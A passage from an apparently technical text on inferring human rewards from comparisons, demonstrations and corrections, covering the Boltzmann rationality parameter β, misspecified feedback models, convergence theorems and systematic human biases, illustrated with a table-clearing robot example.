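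In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which lies on the way. Its behavior in a second maze shows that y is rewarding too. In a third, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives an idea of the relative value of x and y.

An experimenter who can design any setting needs few of them to estimate the value of every state. The first settings offer the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the candidates for the best state each time. The experimenter finds the worst state the same way. In the remaining settings, every other state offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble until the agent switches, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. For d states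 and accuracy ε, the number of settings grows as log(d/ε). With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 settings would be enough.

Nobody can rebuild a kitchen this freely. Amin and Singh also tested a more restricted case, mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the others were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated worth averaged more than 5, even with the best method they tried. They also give a greedy rule for choosing the next maze, with a guarantee similar to the one for choosing questions greedily.

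The household's trolley likewise lets the robot that doesn't know β distinguish the three people who answer identically about F and G, because they pick F over M with probability 0.58, 0.48 and 0.29, respectively. Speed and care add up to 1 for both F and G, so choices between those two reveal only the difference between the two weights, multiplied by β. For M, speed and care add up to 1.4, so a comparison with M gives the robot a second equation, and it can then solve for both w and β.

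A designer can check for this problem before collecting any data by looking for combinations of features that never differ between the options. Combinations that hardly differ are also a problem. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures how well a set of comparisons covers the differences that will matter later, a property it calls *connectivity*. In the paper's simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

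They found a similar pattern in data for training language models. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested each model on general-purpose instructions. The two datasets focused on safety gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third, with smaller differences in reward between answers but much higher connectivity, gave 78%. The dataset that matched the test gave 82%. These results fit the theory, but with only four datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences between them.

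### When the robot stops learning

As in the dishwasher example, the robot's actions limit what it can learn, so acting on its current belief can keep it from getting the evidence it needs. Suppose the person's only control is a stop button, and the robot leans slightly towards care, so it carries out plan G every evening. Since standing still scores the same as G, a Boltzmann-rational person presses the button half the time whatever their w is, so the robot's belief never changes. If w is really 0.8, the robot loses 0.6 in reward every evening without finding out.

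If the robot carried out F, it would learn as much each evening as it would from a question about F and G. It has to try F sometimes even though its belief favours G. These trials can become rarer over time, as long as their total number keeps growing. For example, if the robot tries F on evening n with probability 1/√n, it will try F about 19 times in the first 100 evenings, and the share of evenings spent on trials will fall towards zero.

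Robots that ask questions can get stuck in a similar way. In the earlier example of a stopping rule, the robot asks no more questions once the person has picked G three times in a row. Someone with w = 0.5 does this one time in eight. The robot then stops with 77% of its belief on w = 0.2 and stays there unless something else prompts it to ask. This may sensibly save the person's time, but the belief does not converge on the truth for everyone. The guarantee for greedy questions concerns the volume that the answers remove, so it doesn't rule this out.

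### Where a wrong model leads

If the feedback model is wrong, the log-odds still add up, but they favour whichever θ makes the person's real answers most probable on average. The belief concentrates on the θ that minimises

Σ p(answer) ln [p(answer) / P(answer | θ)],

where p is the person's real answer probability and P is the one that the robot's model assigns. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, now between the real person and the model. Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart later extended it to models with infinitely many parameters, and also showed that the spread of such a belief need not reflect the real uncertainty.

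Suppose w is continuous and a person has w = 0.65 and β = 4. This person picks F over G with probability 0.769, because 4 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = 1.2. A robot that assumes β = 2 reproduces that probability when 2(2w − 1) = 1.2, so its belief converges to w = 0.8. The belief of a robot that assumes β = 8 converges to w = 0.575. After 1,000 answers, the standard deviations of the two beliefs are about 0.02 and 0.005, so the true value is far outside both.

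Neither robot gets any warning from the answers, because each predicts them perfectly. The divergence at the limit is zero, just as it would be with the right model. Mixing the questions changes both the limit and the chance of noticing the mistake:

| Assumed β | Limit, F-or-G questions only | Limit, half F-or-G and half F-or-M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 (correct) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.575 | 0.605 |

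When β is wrong and the robot asks both kinds of question, no single value of w fits all the answers, so the robot settles on a compromise that depends on how often it asks each question. The robot that assumes β = 2 ends up predicting that the person will pick F over M 55% of the time, when the real figure is 48%. A designer could detect this by comparing predictions with answers, but would need about 220 answers to the F-or-M question before the gap exceeded two standard errors.

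When other conditions fail, the belief still converges to the value of w whose predictions diverge least from the person's answers. Suppose the robot knows that β is 4 but considers only w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The person's true w is 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, but the belief concentrates on 0.8 because its divergence is 0.10 nats, compared with 0.15 for 0.5. Or suppose β is 2 and the person is in a hurry on half the evenings, with w = 0.8, and careful on the rest, with w = 0.2. Over many evenings they pick F half the time. A robot that treats w as fixed becomes certain that w = 0.5, which is not the person's w on any evening.

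Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the Boltzmann rule to pairwise comparisons has this kind of limit for any source of data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. They tested this on two simulated sets of answers. One followed the Boltzmann rule, and the other broke it in a way that left the closest-fitting reward unchanged. With 128 comparisons, the learned reward was about 0.25 from that closest fit in both cases. With 131,072, the distance fell to 0.10 for the first set and 0.07 for the second. But the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 0.028 for the first set and only to 0.066 for the second. A reward estimate that has stopped changing is therefore poor evidence that the model is right.

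Pukdee and colleagues also suggest that the Boltzmann rule fits when the preferred and rejected options arise independently, but may fail when someone produces the preferred option by editing the rejected one. A push that bends a robot's trajectory is such an edit, so the same problem plausibly affects physical corrections that the robot treats as comparisons.

### Theorems about beliefs and estimates

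Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) give what they describe as the first proof that a Bayesian reward-inference algorithm concentrates on the truth. Their method, *KD-BIRL*, replaces the Boltzmann likelihood with an estimate from examples. It needs demonstrations from other tasks whose reward functions the designer already knows. To estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward, it gives the most weight to examples with similar rewards and measures how often they contain similar states and actions.

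As the number of examples and the number of demonstrations in the new task both grow without limit, the belief puts almost all its probability on rewards that predict nearly the same behaviour as the true one. The proof assumes that:

- the known rewards cover the space of possible rewards well enough;
- the true likelihood is smooth, and the method narrows its idea of "similar" slowly enough as examples accumulate;
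- the possible rewards form a closed and bounded set;
- the prior gives some probability to rewards whose predictions are arbitrarily close to the truth.

Mandyam and colleagues do not claim that their method can distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour, and their theorem gives no rate of convergence. The method replaces choosing a formula with finding suitable examples, in which people in the known tasks behave as this person would with the same reward. This kind of estimate also works poorly when the reward has many parameters.

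For cases where the person is teaching, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020) prove in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* that the learner's belief converges on the hypothesis being taught when the teacher chooses each example based on the learner's current belief. They assume a finite set of hypotheses and that the teacher and learner start with the same prior and likelihoods. As with the cooking robots, it is hard to guarantee that a real person shares the learner's prior and likelihoods.

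*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives convergence rates for a closely related estimate, the single best weight vector instead of a belief. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features and that the learner knows how actions change the state. The demonstrations must also be independent of each other, and every combination of weights must affect behaviour.

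Once there are enough demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations. The excess error, which is the divergence between the learned behaviour and the person's beyond what the best weights would leave, shrinks at the same rate. Earlier bounds on the excess error shrank only as 1/√n. Cutting it to a tenth could take a hundred times as many demonstrations under those bounds, but takes only ten times as many under the 1/n bound.

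The rate also holds if no weights describe the person exactly, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights. The robots with the wrong β would approach their wrong values of w at this rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on 1/n by more than logarithmic factors when the model is right and actions have predictable effects.

Their measure of error counts an error in the weights more heavily the more it changes behaviour. An estimate can therefore score well even if a weight that had little influence on the demonstrations is still far off, and that weight may matter more in the next task.

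### Good performance without the right belief

A robot can start choosing well long before its belief settles. With a true w of 0.8, β = 2 and a uniform prior over the three values, it picks F over G once the person has chosen F more often than G. After five answers, 92% of such people have done so, although the odds against w = 0.5 are typically only about 2 to 1. A robot that only has to choose between these two plans gains little from the 15 more answers it would need to reach 20 to 1.

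As with the beliefs scored at the start, a wrong belief may do no harm until the trolley arrives. The person with w = 0.65 prefers F to G, and so do the robots that became certain of 0.8 and 0.575. With the trolley, the best plan for this person is M, worth 0.67 against 0.65 for F. The robot that settled on 0.575 chooses M, but the one that settled on 0.8 chooses F and loses 0.02 every time. More answers about F and G would only make that robot more certain of 0.8.

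Mandyam and colleagues' method showed the same separation on a grid of 25 squares where only one corner was rewarding. The average of the belief gave that corner the highest reward but gave some other squares the wrong rewards. An agent following it would still go to the correct corner.

Some guarantees cover only performance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an assistance game that a person and an assistant repeat for T rounds. In each round, the assistant responds to the person's action and both observe the reward. θ can change every round, so a belief may have no fixed value to converge to.

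They compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Finding that pair is computationally hard, so they aim for 1 − 1/e of its reward, about 63%. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

With these algorithms, the total shortfall from the 63% target over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but halving the bound on that average takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players first agree on a code that turns sequences of the person's actions into instructions for the assistant, the total shortfall grows as about √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

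These results require the person to follow a particular algorithm too. The person's preferences can change, but not in response to the assistant's actions, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited without that restriction. The assistant also has to observe the reward after each round, whereas most robots in this field have to infer it.

In the version without a code, the assistant keeps a separate record for each action the person can take and learns which response to that action earns the most reward. It never estimates θ. Like the labels in Griffith and colleagues' method, these records give no estimate of w that would carry over to a new option such as the trolley.

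## Setting how noisy the person is assumed to be

Few people will answer hundreds of questions about dishes. With only a handful of answers, β matters mainly because it determines how far one mistaken answer can move the robot's belief about w. If the robot does get hundreds of answers, assuming the wrong β can make it certain of the wrong w.

### What one slip does

Suppose the robot starts from a uniform belief and w is really 0.8, but the person isn't paying attention and picks the gentle plan G over the fast plan F. The last column shows how many times the person then has to pick F before w = 0.8 is again at least as probable as w = 0.5.

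| Assumed β | Probability of this slip | Belief in w = 0.8 afterwards | Choices of F to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.236 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.154 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 8 |

A person whose β is 2 slips like this in 23% of answers. A robot that assumes β = 5 expects such slips in only 5%, so it takes the slip as strong evidence that the person cares about the plates.

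Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If the person picks an option worth Δ less than the best one, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), a bound that falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Here Δ is 0.6, so the bound is 0.30 at β = 2 and 0.05 at β = 5.

### A default β against a fitted one

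Designers often leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or use one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it is worth measuring β instead. Their simulated people gave feedback about routes across a grid of 100 coloured tiles, and the robot had to infer how much each of the four colours was worth. The robot compared 1,000 candidate reward functions exactly, so approximation errors did not affect the results.

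In a calibration phase, the *fitted* robot gave the simulated person four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and chose the β that made those responses most probable. The *default* robot assumed β = 1, and the *oracle* robot was given the true β. Each robot then inferred a new reward function from five responses.

The experiment covered demonstrations, comparisons and stops. For all three, the fitted robot had significantly lower regret than the default robot when the person was very unreliable, and it did about as well as the oracle. When the person was more reliable than the default robot assumed, fitting made little difference to regret.

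These simulated people made exactly the kind of random mistakes that the robot's model describes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore also simulated demonstrators with three systematic biases:

- *Myopia*: the person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- *Extremal bias*: the person judges a route largely by its best moment.
- *Optimism*: the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes (or underestimates it, in the pessimistic version).

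In this test the oracle was given the exact bias. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, though often by much less than the oracle did. When the simulated person had both biases, Ghosal and colleagues measured a regret of 0.37 for the default robot, 0.11 for the fitted robot and 0.05 for the oracle. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons but barely helped with myopic stops.

Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best-fitting value differed between reward functions, so a β fitted on the calibration tasks was a poor estimate for the next task. Very optimistic or pessimistic behaviour was also about equally far from what every candidate reward predicted, so no value of β could identify the true one. Lowering β makes the robot trust feedback less, but gives it no information about the direction of the person's errors.

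### Is it safer to guess low?

If a designer can't measure β, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing too low rather than too high. Their experiments support this for small amounts of feedback. With myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the robot's performance closer to that of a robot using a fitted β, and raising the default to 5 made performance worse.

The table-clearing example gives a similar result. Suppose the person's β is 2 and they answer five questions about F and G. The expected log loss is then:

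| Assumed β | True w = 0.2 or 0.8 | True w = 0.5 | Average over the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

Halving β raises the average loss by 0.06, while doubling it raises the loss by 0.19. At β = 5 the robot does worse than if it had asked nothing and kept the uniform prior, which has a loss of 1.10. It does well only with people who are indifferent, because it expects anyone with a clear preference to be almost perfectly consistent and so takes mixed answers as a sign of indifference.

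By symmetry, the robot picks whichever of F and G the person chose more often, whatever β it assumes. As before, the harm can appear once the trolley is an option.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe when the person never makes mistakes. They claim that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate (one that makes the observed choice as probable as possible) for any assumed β. The printed proof is wrong because it leaves out Z(θ), the sum over the person's alternatives. For example, a person with w = 0.6 who never makes mistakes always picks F over G. At an assumed β of 2, that choice has a probability of 0.60 under w = 0.6 but 0.77 under w = 0.8, so the true value is not the most likely one.

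The proof fails because it compares options under the true reward, where a perfect chooser's option beats the others, while maximum likelihood compares rewards by how probable they make that option. The claim does hold at β = 0, where every reward is equally likely, and in the limit of infinite β, where every w above 0.5 makes F certain. In between, the robot overestimates the preference. This is harmless if F and G are the only plans, but the person with w = 0.6 would rather use the trolley, and a robot that settles on w = 0.8 would give them 0.08 less reward each time.

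The advice to guess a low β becomes less reliable when there are many answers. For the person with w = 0.65 and β = 4, assuming half the true β moved the long-run estimate of w by 0.15, while assuming double moved it by 0.075. Too low a β exaggerates the preference the answers show, while too high a β pulls the estimate towards indifference. After five answers, the exaggeration is hard to see because the belief is still wide and the prior keeps its mean near the middle.

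Whether it is worse to set β too high or too low depends on the person. For the person with w = 0.65, setting it too low was worse once the trolley arrived. But if the person's true w is 0.8 and true β is 4, a robot that assumes double the true β estimates w = 0.65, so it uses the trolley and loses 0.16 every evening. If it assumes half the true β, its estimate rises to the top of the range and it correctly picks F.

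Ghosal and colleagues found that when the default β was too low, regret hardly changed but the squared error in the reward parameters went up. They suggest this is because adding a constant to a reward function can leave behaviour unchanged. Another possible reason is that the mean of a wide belief is a short vector, which ranks the routes correctly but understates the size of every weight.

Guessing a low β is therefore sensible for a robot that will get only a few answers, but a robot that will work with the same person for months should estimate β instead.

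### The best kind of feedback depends on β

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, which have a larger choice set, give more information than comparisons when people are reliable but less when people are unreliable, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback.

The crossover also happens in the table example. At β = 2, a comparison between F and G yields 0.10 nats of information, while watching the person choose freely among F, G and the trolley yields 0.06. At β = 20, the free choice yields 0.75 nats and the best comparison only 0.55. A careful person uses a different plan for each value of w, so their free choice reveals w almost completely. A careless person often chooses the trolley, which provides little information about w, and a comparison can exclude that option.

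A robot that asks questions uses β both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of each use separately. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three asked for too many bad demonstrations, so using the right β to choose questions was particularly important. In another simulation, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.1 for stops and 0.5 for comparisons, but the robot assumed 10 for all three. In that case, using the right β to interpret the answers mattered more.

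This weakens the common advice to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues found that this approach needed fewer questions, but how many fewer depends on how well people can demonstrate.

Ghosal and colleagues then tried fitted values of β with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each route spent on each colour.

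Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth. Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, most clearly, when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

The study supports measuring β separately for each kind of feedback when one kind is much harder to give. But it is small, and its error bars are calculated as if the 35 trials were independent, although only seven people produced them. The interface also guaranteed a large gap in reliability between demonstrations and comparisons, and many real tasks may not have such a gap.

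### Measuring β with calibration tasks

Calibration works because β is the only unknown when the reward is given. Suppose the designer tells the person to imagine they are in a hurry, with w = 0.8, and asks them to choose between F and G 20 times. If they pick F 15 times, the odds are 3 to 1, and

β = ln 3 / 0.6 = 1.8,

where 0.6 is the difference in reward between the plans. The standard error is about 0.9, so even 20 answers leave β quite uncertain. In their simulations, Ghosal and colleagues report average errors of only about 0.05. Their routes crossed many tiles, so the choices probably carried more information than a single choice between two plans.

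A more serious difficulty is that the person has to act on a preference that isn't theirs, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge won't always be possible. Someone following a written instruction may also be more consistent than someone following their own taste. Calibration would then overestimate β, which does more harm than underestimating it when there are few answers.

A calibrated β is also valid only for rewards on the scale used to calibrate it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* avoids committing to one scale by comparing its preference models at a series of scales, each a fixed multiple of the last. A designer can likewise try several values of β. If the robot would choose the same plan at β = 1, 2 and 4, there is little reason to measure β more precisely.

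### Learning β and the weights together

The robot can also skip calibration and keep a joint belief over θ and β, just as it can keep one over θ and a teaching strategy. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, tested this with simulated people steering a robot through areas with speed limits, one-way roads and restricted zones. They treat β as a measure of expertise (their β is a temperature, the inverse of the β here). After 20 demonstrations from each person, a robot with a joint belief had roughly a hundredth of the regret of one that assumed a fixed, wrong level of expertise.

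That comparison favors the joint learner, because the researchers always took the wrong level from a different expertise group and included the true values among the joint learner's candidates. When the true values weren't included, its regret was about six times higher. The joint learner could usually tell experts from novices after five demonstrations, but it needed about 15 to estimate the weights well, and 20 were too few to distinguish between very unreliable people.

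The joint belief can work only if the questions separate β from the weights. As before, a person with w = 0.8 and β = 2 chooses between F and G with the same probabilities as a person with w = 0.65 and β = 4. Suppose the robot can also stack the plates with cloths between them, giving speed 1 and care 0.5. The first person would choose this plan over G with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.87. The robot can use this question to tell them apart, but it would need about 170 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1.

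A question on which everyone agrees is much better for this purpose. If one plan has speed 1 and care 1 and another has speed 0 and care 0, the first is better by exactly 1 for every w. A person with β = 2 would pick the worse plan 12% of the time, and a person with β = 4 only 2% of the time, so about 23 answers would be enough. The weakness is that the Boltzmann rule assumes the same β for easy and hard questions, while people who are careless about hard questions may almost never get such an obvious one wrong.

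Money can play the same role. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) models people who choose between options, each with a private cost and a known payment. Their choices reveal only the product of β and the cost weights, but the payment is multiplied by β alone. If the payments vary enough, the robot can estimate β from them and divide the product by it to recover the weights. This assumes that people value a pound the same way in every task.

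With little data, the joint belief may stay split between explanations. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues applied their method to six people who had each drawn rules on a warehouse map and then steered a robot through it once. For one of them, the belief had two peaks, one where the person was skilled and didn't care about using the preferred roads, and one where they were unskilled and didn't care about avoiding restricted areas. A robot that kept only the average would act on a mixture of the two that neither explanation supports.

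The two people who took the longest routes were estimated to have low expertise and a strong preference for short routes. These estimates may be right, since the two also broke the most rules. But nobody knows their true weights, and a low fitted β can also mean that the reward omits something the person cared about.

### When one β is not enough

The methods so far give each person one β, or one for each kind of feedback. Recent work lets β vary more finely, including between people. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of annotators with shared values, and averages the temperatures when an annotation reflects several groups' values. A higher temperature corresponds to a lower β. A household robot could similarly learn that one person answers carefully and another taps the nearest option. It would need enough answers from each person, and its reward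 estimates would have to be on a common scale before the temperatures could be compared.

β can also differ between features within one question. A person comparing two motions may watch how close the arm gets to the laptop and ignore how high it holds the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own coefficient:

P(A) ∝ exp(Σ β_l θ_l φ_l(A)),

where β_l = 0 means that the person ignored feature l. The robot works out which features earlier demonstrations taught badly, tells the person to focus on those, and sets β_l to 0 for all the others.

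In a study with 12 people, these instructions significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions per task. A prior that discarded what the demonstrations had implied about the badly taught features also significantly improved it, and the two worked better together. People found the questions easier with instructions but did not significantly prefer having the instructions. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

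That uncertainty matters because the model assumes the person completely ignores every other feature. Even when simulated people did ignore them, the instructions had a drawback. With one badly taught feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to trade it off against the rest. The study with 12 participants also used a correct list of the badly taught features, which a real robot would have to estimate.

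A third approach sets β separately for each answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice between two texts. If that probability is D, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D))),

where c is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. They trained language models on simulated preferences in which the biased answer won three times out of four. With a separate β for each answer, the trained model gave the correct answer to 67.6% of test questions. With β fixed at any of four values, or set at random, it managed about 2%. The same model before this training had scored 42.4%.

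The fixed values failed because lowering β for every answer weakens the good evidence along with the bad. If most answers point the wrong way, the combined evidence still will. The new method succeeded because the judge added information about which answers to distrust. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time.

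This β depends on which answer the person gave, so the formula is no longer a proper feedback model. For example, if the unbiased answer is better by 1 and would get β = 0.9, while the biased answer would get β = 0.1, the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1.19 instead of 1. The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence, and part of what it learns comes from the judge's opinion rather than the person's. Horter and colleagues recognise that overriding what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic. Overriding them is easier to defend on questions with a correct answer, like those in their study, than on preferences about how to clear a table.

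People can also change over time. Someone who is getting used to the buttons will make fewer slips, which a rising β describes well. Someone who has never used the trolley may instead be wrong about how much they will like it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models this second case by keeping β constant and replacing the true reward with the person's current estimate, R̂_t:

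P(a) ∝ exp(β R̂_t(a)).

The person's estimate approaches the true reward, and their total error over T choices grows no faster than T^α, for some α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the bound on the average error per choice halves each time the number of choices quadruples.

How the robot should treat the early answers depends on which of the two changes occurred. If β was low at first, those answers are noisy but still favor what the person prefers on average, so the robot can keep them and give them less weight. If the person was mistaken about the trolley, they may have rejected it consistently for weeks. A robot that estimated β from those rejections would conclude that the person was highly reliable and become confident that they dislike the trolley.

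## When the person's errors are systematic

People's mistakes are often biased in one direction. They underestimate how long a job will take, overrate their control over chance events, or settle for a small reward because it comes sooner. A robot can't learn the direction of these mistakes by lowering β, and collecting more answers doesn't average them out.

### Writing a bias into the person's planning

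A standard way to find the best plan is the *Bellman update*, which revises the value V of each state s using the values of the states that might follow it:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here P is the probability of each next state s′, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. A perfectly rational person repeats the update until the values stop changing, then takes the best action in every state. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan model biased people by changing only one part of the update.

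Suppose that carrying the plates in a stack is worth 1 if they arrive safely and −1 if they break, which happens 20% of the time. Carrying them one at a time is always worth 0.5. The table shows the reward each person expects from each plan.

| Person | Change to the update | Stack | Singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | none | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Optimist | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′) exp(ω[r + γV(s′)]), with ω = 1 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
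| Pessimist | the same, with ω = −1 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Illusion of control | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′)ⁿ, with n = 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Loss-averse | a gain r becomes ln(1 + r), and a loss becomes −c ln(1 + \|r\|), with c = 2 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The pessimist and the loss-averse person carry the plates one at a time, although carrying them in a stack has a higher expected reward under their own reward function. A robot that assumes they plan well will overestimate how heavily their reward function penalizes breakages.

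To model a short horizon, Chan and colleagues apply the update only h times, so the person ignores everything more than h steps away. If fetching the trolley takes four steps and no plate moves until then, someone who looks three steps ahead will never fetch it, however much they want the plates moved. Lowering γ has a similar but more gradual effect.

### Biased people can reveal more

Chan and colleagues tested whether a robot learns most from someone who plans perfectly, using 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each of these three rewards could take one of four values, which gave 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The robot knew the person's bias exactly.

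For every type of bias except loss aversion, the robot learned more from at least one setting of the bias than from perfect planning. After 30 steps of behaviour, the most informative person was an optimist with ω = 3.16. The second most informative was a person with n = 0.1, which is the opposite of an illusion of control because they act as if every possible outcome were about equally likely. Many other settings made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

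A bias makes rewards easier to infer when it causes people with different rewards to behave differently. In one small grid, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1, so the robot can tell the two cases apart.

Planning fewer steps ahead also made a person's reward easier to infer in a simulated driving task. The driver wanted to merge into another lane while keeping close to a target speed, and the robot had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. The log loss was 1.383 when the driver planned seven steps ahead, 0.824 at five steps and 0.690 at three, compared with ln 4, or 1.386, for a uniform prior. At seven steps, drivers merged between two cars whatever their weight on speed. At five or three, drivers who cared enough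 about speed overtook by leaving the road. The losses fit this explanation. If only one of the four weights produces different behaviour, the loss is (3/4) ln 3 = 0.824, and if the weights split into two pairs, with the same behaviour within each pair, it is ln 2 = 0.693.

Chan and colleagues also prove that rational behaviour can reveal nothing about a person's reward in a case where Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals it fully. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. But the proof assumes that the robot knows this probability exactly. At β = 1, a robot that only observes choices would need about 1,200 of them to reach odds of 20 to 1 between θ = 5 and θ = 6.

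One suggestion in the study is that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. The study includes no test of this, and a person who is taught a bias may not show it consistently enough for the robot to rely on it.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

The benefit disappears if the robot doesn't model the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume Boltzmann choice with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias, the resulting harm to inference was much larger than the differences between biases. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the person and keep its prior.

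To see how this happens in the table-clearing example, suppose an optimist imagines that the fast plan F has care 0.5 when it really has care 0, but otherwise chooses between F and G by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. The next table gives the w that each of two robots settles on after many answers. One robot assumes the person has no bias. The other accounts for optimism but underestimates it, assuming the person imagines that F has care 0.3.

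| True w | Robot assuming no bias | Robot assuming too little optimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The person with w = 0.4 would be better off with G, but picks F 55% of the time because they expect fewer breakages than there will be. The robot that assumes no bias concludes that they prefer speed. Fitting β can't help, because at any positive β the robot favours whichever plan the person picks more often.

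The other robot assumes the wrong amount of optimism, but its error is less than half as large for w = 0.2 and it gets the right plan for w = 0.4. Chan and colleagues also found that a robot that knew the type of bias but not its degree often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another (a low γ for a short horizon, or the reverse) was also better than assuming Boltzmann choice.

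Assuming the wrong type of bias can be just as misleading as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the paper would take, but a robot that assumes people overvalue immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

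### How far a small modelling error can spread

No designer will describe a person's biases perfectly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct reward parameters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. In both, the model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those the robot assumes.

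The discouraging theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push. For any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts. The person differs from the model only when θ has one particular value, in which case they strongly favour tiny intervals around the observed actions. These intervals can be narrow enough to keep the divergence below any level you choose. The observed actions are then the most probable ones for this person, but the robot's model leaves out this preference, so the robot infers a very different θ.

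Hong and colleagues state that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. In general, the figure should be a quarter. If w lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and the robot's estimate is 0.5, the truth is at most 0.3 away, so the squared error can't exceed 0.09, which is a quarter of the largest squared distance, 0.36. The theorem's main point still holds after this correction, but it requires the person's quirk to match data that the robot hasn't collected yet, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

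The encouraging theorem rules such people out by assuming that the action probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. This means that for some c > 0, every state s, every action a and every pair θ and θ′,

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

(The published version has θ − θ′ in the middle term by mistake.) As the parameters move in a straight line, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards at least as sharply as c requires. Under this assumption,

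expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

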